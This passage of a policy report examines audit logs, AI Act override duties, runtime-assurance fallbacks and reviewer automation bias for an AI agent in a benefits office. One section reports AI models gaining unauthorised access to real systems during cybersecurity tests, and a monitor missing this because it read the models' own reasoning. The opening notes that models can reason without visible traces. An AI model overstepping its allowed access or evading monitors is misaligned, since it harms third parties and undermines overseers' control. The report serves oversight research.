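The agent could write down its reasons, but those might not be what produced the result. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. These include maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for earlier models. Even a log of everything an agent writes may therefore not show how it reached its answer. The office could instead rerun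 the case with one fact changed to see whether the result changes. It would need the log to identify the exact software version and the full input, and it would need to repeat the test several times because language models can give different answers to the same question.

### What makes an agent auditable?

Nian and colleagues set five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Hashes help with only one of them, the integrity of the evidence.

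| Condition | The auditor's question | How the benefits office could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows an income check but not the figure |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out a blocked first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the system followed the rules? | The log has no field for the caseworker's signature |
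| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the correspondence agent but not the agent that instructed it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit old entries |

Each condition has its own measures. For actions, coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that are stored for each. If the office logs all 2,000 refusals but stores only six of the nine fields, it scores 100 per cent for coverage and 67 per cent for fidelity. A supplier that advertised only the coverage figure would make the log look more complete than it is.

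When a rule π meets a log L, three results are possible:

π(L) ∈ {comply, violate, ⊥}

The symbol ⊥ means that the log does not contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always ⊥ if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule requires. Suppose the rule is that caseworkers must open the payslips before they sign. If the software does not record who opens documents, nobody can tell from the log whether the office followed the rule in any of its 2,000 refusals, however many other events the log contains. The office should therefore decide which rules it will need to check before it chooses its log format.

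One scale for log integrity has four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain, and digital signatures that outsiders can verify. An operator that holds the signing key could still rewrite the log and sign it again, so even a signed log needs a root of trust outside the operator's control.

### How strong is the evidence?

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. They first scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, of which the scanner classed 269 as critical. About 64 per cent involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a language model. The researchers argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but they did not examine the projects' records.

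The count of 617 weaknesses may also be too high, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest-confidence group. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms.

The results on speed are more convincing. A gate called Aegis checked each tool call before it ran and wrote a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody at the benefits office would notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 sample attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. However, its entries identified only the immediate actor and the session, not everyone who had passed the task along.

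The last experiment tested what auditors can recover when there is no log. The researchers hid statistical signals in the words each agent generated, so an auditor with the right key could tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text correctly. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, it scored only 22 to 24 per cent, far too low to assign blame. The method also cannot recover information that nobody recorded, such as which payslip an agent relied on.

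Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a complete working system, and they don't say what score would be good enough. For now, their framework works better as a list of questions to ask a supplier than as a pass-or-fail test.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 does not list helping an individual to appeal as a purpose.

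The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It has no such list for benefits agents, so an office could arguably comply without recording the income figure behind each refusal.

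Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the supplier hosts the agent, the office may control very few of the logs and will need a contract that gives it access. None of these three articles requires hashes, signatures or an outside copy of the root.

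Six months is a short time for a benefits office to keep its logs. If it deleted every entry after six months, by the end of its first year it would have lost the records of 600 of its 1,200 wrong refusals. A tenant who appealed late could then be in the same position as the nurse in *I v. Finland*, who needed records that the hospital had not kept. She could argue from the words about the system's purpose that the office should keep its logs at least until the time for appeals has passed.

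Technical standards are meant to supply the details. At the end of 2025, two relevant standards were still drafts: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. An office that buys an agent before the standards are ready should write the nine fields into the contract.

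### Could a tenant use the log to contest a refusal?

Under Article 14(2) of the Convention, people must have enough information to contest a decision. The Council of Europe commentary adds that the information should be "sufficiently clear and meaningful" and suit the context.

Many agent logs list little more than times, tool names and status codes. For the tenant with irregular earnings, such a log might show that the agent read her documents at 10:41, calculated her entitlement at 10:42 and sent a letter at 14:16, each with the status "OK". The table compares this log with the nine-field record.

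| What the tenant needs to know | Typical log | Nine-field record |
|---|---|---|
| Which income figure did the office use? | Not recorded | €2,100, from the January payslip |
| Which rule did it apply? | Not recorded | The €1,500 limit |
| Did it average her earnings? | Not recorded | No average appears, so probably not |
| Who approved the refusal? | Not recorded | Caseworker 14 |
| Does the agent often make this mistake? | Not recorded | One case cannot show this |

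The typical log clearly fails the test. The nine-field record would probably be enough for a lawyer, but a tenant without a lawyer might not know that the office should have averaged her earnings. To find the mistake herself, she needs a sentence in the letter such as "We used your January earnings of €2,100; if your earnings vary, we should use a three-month average." Software can fill in the figure from the log, and the office can write the rest once for all letters.

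Article 14(2) also covers contesting the use of the system itself, where relevant and appropriate. To do that, a tenant would need to know how often the agent gets irregular earnings wrong, which no individual record can show. The Council of Europe notes that redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations. A tenants' association could make such a complaint if the office published its error rates or gave a trusted researcher access to the whole log.

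The office may not have to disclose everything. According to the commentary, exceptions are possible for public order, security and other important public interests, within the limits of human rights law. The office might use such an exception to withhold the details of its fraud checks, but it would be much harder to justify hiding a tenant's own income figure from her.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

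A detailed log is a privacy risk. At 10,000 cases a month, it would soon contain the earnings and family circumstances of a large part of the city. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, while an auditor would like every field kept for as long as possible. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and mention redaction, restricted access and selective recording as possible answers, but do not establish which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

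The GDPR's right to erasure only partly conflicts with keeping logs, because it does not apply where the law requires an organisation to keep the data or where the data is necessary for legal claims. The office can therefore refuse to erase a tenant's entry while the AI Act requires it to keep the log, or while her appeal is pending. It has weaker grounds for keeping all 8,000 monthly awards for ten years just because they might be useful.

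Hashes make deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the checks that protect the others. The simplest solution is to keep personal data and a long random number outside the log, and put only a hash of the two together in the log. When the retention period ends, the office deletes the data and the number but keeps the hash. If the hash covered only the data, anyone could recover an income figure by hashing every amount from €0 to €5,000 in cents, which is only about 500,000 possibilities.

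The office can also encrypt each tenant's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when it no longer needs the entries. Crosby and Wallach describe a version that leaves a few labels readable, such as the date or type of event, so auditors can check that the log is complete and in order without reading anyone's payslips.

Crosby and Wallach also designed a method of "safe deletion", which lets an operator prove that it deleted only what the rules allowed. Each hash in the tree also covers a label summarising the entries below it, for instance whether they include a refusal. If a branch contains only awards, the office can delete its entries and keep the branch's top hash and label. An auditor can then recompute the root from what remains and confirm that the office deleted no refusals. Crosby and Wallach tested the method on four million events by deleting all except those from one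 computer, which removed 98 per cent of the events and about 95 per cent of the tree's hashes and labels.

The labels cannot change later, because the hashes cover them. The office can therefore set a rule to keep refusals longer than awards, but not a rule to keep only appealed cases, because when it writes the entry it does not yet know who will appeal. Comparing error rates between groups requires data on the people who correctly received benefits, so the office would need to save those totals before deleting awards early.

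Once entries are deleted, the office can no longer produce proofs that depend on them. If a tenant's appeal is still open when her entries are due for deletion, the office should first copy them and their inclusion proofs into her appeal file. Her lawyer could then check the entries against the regulator's copy of the root even after the rest of that month's log has been deleted.

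## How does human override work, and when does it come too late?

A log can show months later that the benefits agent ignored a tenant's average earnings, but it can't prevent the same mistake in the next letter. Somebody has to step in while the agent is working, or undo what it has already done. Human override includes several powers to do this, and software that supports one may not support the others.

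### Six forms of override

| Form | In the benefits office | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | A caseworker ignores the agent's draft and decides the claim herself | Drafts that have no effect on their own; access to the original papers |
| Pause | A manager holds all refusals for an afternoon | Saved progress, so that work resumes without lost or repeated steps |
| Stop | A manager ends everything the agent is doing | A switch that the agent cannot change and that cuts off its tools; a safe state to stop in |
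| Take over | Caseworkers finish the claims the agent had open | A view of how far each claim has got; a way to process claims without the agent |
| Reverse | The office withdraws a refusal and pays the arrears | A record of what each decision set in motion; an undo step for each kind of action |
| Withdraw from use | The city gives up the agent altogether | Another way of doing the work; records that stay readable afterwards |

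Pausing an agent partway through a piece of work can cause harm. If a tenant moves house and the agent closes her old claim before it opens the new one, a pause between the two steps leaves her with no claim. The software should therefore pause only between complete pieces of work.

Whether people can take over from the system depends more on staff than on software. If a caseworker needs 40 minutes to decide a claim by hand and works 120 hours a month, the office would need about 56 caseworkers to decide its 10,000 monthly claims. If it employs only the four it needs for checking refusals, they could decide about 720 claims a month.

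### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act covers override in two points of Article 14(4), which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces in its amended form. Under point (d), the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or "a similar procedure" that lets the system halt "in a safe state".

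Both points bind the provider, which must supply the system in a form that gives the overseers these powers "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (e) sets no time limit and does not require a literal button, so a provider whose only stop procedure was a call to its support desk might argue that it complied. That argument would be weak for an agent that could do a lot of damage in an hour, because Article 14(3) requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy.

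Point (d) covers outputs but not all their consequences. A caseworker who reverses a refusal in the software satisfies its wording, but the tenant still needs the payments she missed, and somebody may have to write to her landlord.

### Why stopping can do harm

Suppose the manager discovers the income errors and stops the agent for five of the month's 20 working days. The stop prevents the agent from drafting about 25 wrong refusals, but it also delays 2,000 awards to tenants who need help with their rent. If the agent also released the monthly payments to existing tenants, a stop on the last day of the month could leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent on the first.

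Article 14 does not define a safe state, and the right one depends on what the system does. In the conceptual paper *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) points out that suddenly cutting power to a medical device or a self-driving car can endanger life, so these systems need a tested fallback or a restricted mode instead. For administrative work, Ahn suggests measures such as cancelling transactions, withdrawing the agent's access and holding actions for approval.

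For the benefits office, a sensible safe state would block new refusals and suspensions, keep paying existing claims at the last confirmed amount, and pass new claims to caseworkers. The office would overpay some people for a while, but it can correct an overpayment more easily than an eviction. It needs to plan this state beforehand, because a manager in an emergency can only use the switches that the supplier has built. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly recommends a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the service.

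### How many wrong actions happen before a stop?

Suppose the office lets the agent suspend payments by itself, and a faulty update makes it suspend correct claims at 10 a minute. The damage before a stop is

harmful actions = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

If the staff need 30 minutes to notice the problem, 10 to decide and one to halt the agent, it makes 10 × (30 + 10 + 1) = 410 wrong suspensions before it stops. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

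| Change | Term it shortens | Calculation | Wrong suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to one suspension a minute | Rate | 1 × 41 | 41 |
| Alert a manager when suspensions run far above normal | Notice: 30 minutes to 2 | 10 × 13 | 130 |
| Let the duty manager stop the agent without asking anyone | Decide: 10 minutes to 1 | 10 × 32 | 320 |
| Cut off payment access with a single switch | Halt: 1 minute to 6 seconds | 10 × 40.1 | 401 |
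| All four | All | 1 × 3.1 | About 3 |

The better stop button prevents only nine wrong suspensions because the staff spend most of the 41 minutes unaware that anything is wrong. Errors that accumulate slowly can do as much damage as fast ones. The agent ordinarily makes only five wrong refusals a working day, but if caseworkers miss them and nobody sees the pattern for six months, the office will have sent 600.

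Even with all four changes, three tenants lose their payments for a time. This may be tolerable if the office can restore the money the next morning. But if the agent also writes to each landlord that the benefit has stopped, a landlord may start eviction proceedings, and stopping the agent won't retract the letter. An action like that needs an approval gate instead. AESIA applies the same reasoning in its example of a system that proposes financial aid for families, where an official validates each amount beforehand because the effects on people's rights can be hard to reverse.

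### Fallbacks that act before a person can

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times by radio to recover. The instructor noticed and decided within seconds, but the only person who could carry out the order was unconscious. Around the third call, an automatic system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

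This is an example of runtime assurance. An independent monitor watches the main controller, which may be a person or an AI system, and hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback when a limit is near. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Sha, one of its developers, explains the principle with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the items are in order and none has changed. If the fast program fails the check or takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

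Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated flight software is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that a second, simpler controller can handle. The simpler controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had worked for more than 25 years.

In the benefits office, the fallback could be a short program that keeps paying every existing claim at the last confirmed amount. It has to take over before the number of wrong suspensions reaches the limit, because that number can rise between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to switch early by a margin based on how fast things can change and how long the monitor waits between checks. If the office could tolerate 30 wrong suspensions, 10 could happen each minute, and the monitor checked the count once a minute, the fallback would have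 to take over at 20. At that rate, it would take over after two minutes, without a manager having to act.

Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish fallbacks that give control back as soon as conditions look safe from "latched" fallbacks, which keep control until a set release condition is met. The office needs a latched fallback. If the trigger were 20 suspensions in the past hour, the count would drop to zero an hour after the fallback took over, and an unlatched fallback would then let the faulty agent start again.

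### What the proofs cover

A monitor must act while the fallback can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a crash. The mathematical proofs are largely about finding the last moment when the fallback can still work.

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, produced a computer-checked proof for the Simplex design at NASA. An engineer who uses it has to show three things about a particular system:

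1. The system starts in a safe condition.
2. While the untrusted controller is running, the system stays safe, and the fallback can still rescue it whenever the monitor detects a problem.
3. From any such point, the fallback keeps the system safe.

The whole system is then safe whatever the untrusted controller does within its modelled limits. Slagel and colleagues applied the proof to a vehicle that must stop at least a distance D from a wall at distance W, and that can accelerate and brake at up to A. Working through the proof revealed how often the monitor has to check:

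τ = √((W − D) / A)

With 90 metres of usable road and A = 10 metres per second squared, the longest safe gap between checks is three seconds. In that time a car starting from rest could cover 45 metres and reach 30 metres a second, and it would need the other 45 metres to stop.

The fallback does not always have to be proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a decision module that checks each new backup plan as the system runs and keeps the last plan that passed. They prove that the system stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense, as long as it starts with a safe plan, the decision module is correct and the model of the system is accurate.

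Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from the model. The monitor and fallback must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes either of them and leaves the equipment unprotected. The benefits office should therefore not run its stop mechanism on the same server as the agent.

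Such proofs can't cover open-ended legal and moral limits. A formula about distance and speed can define "safe" for the car, and physics predicts what happens next, but no equation predicts how a refusal will affect a tenant's life, and no measurement shows when her treatment becomes unfair. Ahn accepts that existing proofs hold only within defined system models, and offers no proof of the paper's broad moral principle. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would likewise limit formal proof to the parts of a system whose correctness people can specify and check independently. The office could prove that its agent never suspends more than 30 payments before the fallback takes over, but not that those suspensions were lawful.

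A monitor can help a lot even without a proof. In robot simulations by Qin and colleagues, continuous monitoring cut the share of unsafe actions that continued from 100 to 22.2 per cent, and attempts to recover succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time.

### When the operator is wrong about what is happening

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

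Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), shows that the company took months to notice the problem but halted its tests quickly once it did. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection until Anthropic began a review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day. It found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, about seven months later, because its first search had missed those records.

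The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone with the right information to intervene. But operators need to know what is happening before they can stop it, and the people responsible mistakenly believed that the tests could not reach anything real.

A monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic later ran one on the most serious case, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. When given only the actions, their results and the instructions, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors, designed to block attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably.

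Anthropic had made a similar error. In July, it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures in which the models believed they were in an exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had also discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

The benefits office could repeat the mistake by running an update in "test mode" while the mail server is still connected. Staff would see wrong refusals on the screen but leave the agent running because they thought no letters were being sent. A simple precaution is to have the test system first send a letter to the office's own address, and to continue the test only if nothing arrives. During the test, somebody should also watch the mail server's count of letters sent, since the agent's dashboard may be wrong.

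### Many agents at once

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working alone. If the benefits office ran 20 agents and each wrongly suspended 10 payments a minute, they would suspend 8,200 in the 41 minutes before a stop. If each agent had an alarm set at 20 suspensions an hour, the group could still suspend almost 400 payments an hour without setting off any of them. The office therefore needs an alarm on the total as well.

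Stopping one agent may achieve little if another picks up its work. Cutting off access at the payment system, which all the agents have to use, is more reliable. But an abrupt stop could leave many claims half finished, including some that one agent has closed and another has not yet reopened. Mehmood and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a swarm of aircraft, which cannot stop in the air. They suggest flying each aircraft in its own circle, away from the others, until people can step in. The office equivalent would be for each agent to take no new work while ordinary software completes or undoes the claims in progress.

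### Who can press the button?

Human override works only if the person overseeing the system has the authority to stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and paragraph 103 of the Convention's Explanatory Report recommends the same. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay.

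This duty to suspend applies to the office as an organisation, so the office still has to decide which of its staff can act. If the manager had to wait two hours for a director's permission, the delay would increase the number of wrong suspensions from 410 to 10 × (30 + 120 + 1) = 1,510.

The manager's authority to stop the agent doesn't help much if using it hurts her career. When she stops the agent, everyone sees 2,000 awards arrive late, but nobody can identify the tenants who would have been wrongly refused. If her superiors judge her by processing times, she has a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping it. The office could exclude the hours when the agent is stopped from its targets and promise in writing not to penalise a reasonable stop that turns out to be a false alarm.

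The supplier may have the same problem. If the office pays for each completed decision, every stop costs the supplier money, so the office should control the switch itself.

Restarting an AI system needs different rules from stopping it. Ahn would allow a restart only after someone has found the cause, tested the repair and obtained authorisation, with separate people responsible for different steps. Under these rules, any duty manager in the benefits office could stop the agent at once, but restarting it would need a second official who had seen the test results.

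## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A manager who can stop the benefits agent and a caseworker about to sign a refusal both still have to notice that something is wrong. The mistakes can be hard to see. In the letter that relied on a tenant's January earnings of €2,100, the figure matches a real payslip, so only someone who remembers that the office averages irregular earnings over three months would object.

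Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. A caseworker with this bias signs the letter because the agent is usually right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is good. If it led a caseworker to overturn one in twenty of the 1,900 correct refusals, 95 people a month would get a benefit they do not qualify for. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to answer too many requests.

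Paragraph 75 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists automation bias as a source of discrimination, along with confirmation bias, biased developers and biased training data. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias. Experiments suggest that awareness alone gives limited protection.

### The case against relying on reviewers

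Governments often add a human reviewer to make an unreliable algorithm acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that do this and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. He also argued that, by assuming people can do it, the policies make governments feel safe adopting faulty algorithms and let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility for the harm.

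Green would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, similarly called for testing whether human oversight prevents harm and for not relying on it where it fails those tests. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also warns that adding a person "does not inherently ensure better outcomes". Since Green wrote, researchers have learned more about which mistakes people miss and how well people supervise AI agents.

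### Which mistakes do reviewers miss?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and based the errors on ones that language models make. Each person checked ten tables, but only the last seven, four of which contained errors, counted towards the results.

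Participants caught 82 per cent of the copying slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong year or row. They caught only 31 per cent of the mistakes that they could see only by applying a rule from the instructions. These percentages are rough because each kind of error appeared in very few tables.

The benefits agent's mistake with irregular earnings is the kind people missed most. The number is on the payslip, but the agent applied the rule to it wrongly. If caseworkers did no better than these participants, 69 of the 100 wrong refusals would go out. They should do better, since they know benefits law and the participants had only a short tutorial, but the office shouldn't expect them to find misapplied rules as easily as typing errors.

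Participants rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant the extra work of typing in the right value. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also more correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, though it may have been too small to have an effect.

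These were paid online workers, and professionals may take more care over their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. It covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, and the studies that did find the bias among experts doing realistic work generally found much less of it.

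The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did badly. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
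|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment had a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept, so it cannot show how many patients a real product would harm.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a trial of a real system, in which pathologists' diagnoses were more accurate with AI help than without it. The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and 12 diagnoses met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Harm was rare partly because the AI was wrong only 2.3 per cent of the time. The benefits agent is wrong in 5 per cent of its refusals, so its reviewers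 have more errors to catch.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

A reviewer might catch many errors and still let discrimination through. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

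The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no AI advice, advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. They told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people more cautious. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias, but the professionals' preference for some nationalities remained.

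The professionals often ignored the AI's advice, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They therefore lost much of the benefit of the advice and still took on some of its bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

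This could happen in the benefits office without changing its overall figures. Suppose again that foreign-born tenants receive 60 of the 100 wrong refusals and are six times as likely as others to receive one. If the caseworker catches half of these 60 but three-quarters of the other 40, she catches 60 in total. The error rate falls for both groups, but foreign-born tenants are now 12 times as likely as others to be wrongly refused. The office therefore needs to measure the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch in each group.

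### How closely do people supervise agents?

Users of AI coding agents may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. Anthropic reported in an early account that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do.

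High approval rates do not necessarily mean that people trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. Experienced users may also supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. They turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

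Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

That fall fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so some of it may reflect differences between the testers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its automatic filter. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

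People did much better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 60 per cent of those.

Their answers depended heavily on how the action sounded. Only 21 per cent let the agent announce their travel publicly, while 88 per cent let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have wanted the call even though nobody had asked for it. A wrong refusal is different because the law determines whether the tenant qualifies, and the letter may not look unusual to the caseworker.

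### One reviewer and 2,000 refusals

Suppose the benefits office allows five minutes for each check. Checking its 2,000 monthly refusals then takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job with no time for meetings or holidays. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the 100 wrong refusals, the office still sends out the other 40. Each has a valid signature and a complete log entry, so the approval gate and the log have both worked as designed.

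This is still much better than no review. The reviewer prevents 60 wrong refusals, and preventing each one takes less than three hours, which is worthwhile if even a few of them would have led to evictions.

The outcome depends on how much time she has. A simple model assumes that each minute of checking finds the same share of the errors that remain. If five minutes finds 60 per cent, the number of wrong refusals sent after *t* minutes per letter is

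sent = 100 × 0.4^(t/5)

| Minutes per refusal | Hours of review a month | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong refusals sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 17 | 83 |
| 2 | 67 | 31 | 69 |
| 5 | 167 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 333 | 84 | 16 |

If the caseload doubled and the office hired nobody, the reviewer would have two and a half minutes per letter. There would be 200 wrong refusals a month, and about 126 of them would go out, more than three times as many as before.

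The model probably overestimates the value of long checks. A reviewer who does not know the averaging rule will miss the mistake whether they spend two minutes or ten. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones, and the evidence that slower workers were more accurate was mixed. A log showing that a caseworker signed after eight seconds is good evidence of a poor check, but a log showing ten minutes is much weaker evidence of a careful one.

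### What a low override rate means

Offices often judge review by the override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that people reject. The reviewer who catches 60 of the 100 wrong refusals has a rate of 3 per cent. Provided that she never rejects a correct refusal, the rate is

override rate = share of refusals that are wrong × share of wrong refusals caught

An outsider who knows only the 3 per cent figure cannot work out the agent's error rate or the share of errors the reviewer catches. The figure would be the same if the agent got 3 per cent of its refusals wrong and the reviewer caught them all, or if the agent got 30 per cent wrong and the reviewer caught a tenth of them. This low rate is as ambiguous as the Russian judges' high approval rate for phone tapping.

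The office can plant errors to find out whether the system is good or the reviewer is inattentive. Each month it could mix 50 refusal letters with known mistakes into her queue. If she rejects 30 of them, she catches about 60 per cent of mistakes, so her 60 overrides of real letters imply about 100 real mistakes. The test would take her about four hours a month.

With only fifty cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent, which would put the number of wrong refusals sent between about 21 and 70. After six months and 300 planted cases, the margin of error would shrink to between five and six percentage points either way.

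The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. If the office planted swapped digits, the reviewer might catch 82 per cent and still miss most cases of irregular earnings. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planted errors can overstate how many real ones people find. It also cites research showing that people searching for something rare are more likely to miss it. Adding 50 mistakes to 2,000 letters raises the error rate from 5 to about 7 per cent, so the test makes errors slightly more common.

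The planted letters should be about invented tenants, and the mail server must block them even if the reviewer signs them. Afterwards she should be told which ones she missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and planted cases would provide that feedback.

A measured catch rate also matters under Article 15 of the Convention, which requires the safeguards to be effective. A government would struggle to call its review effective if its reviewers caught 14 per cent of planted errors, and would have little evidence either way if it had never tested them.

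### Other ways to improve review

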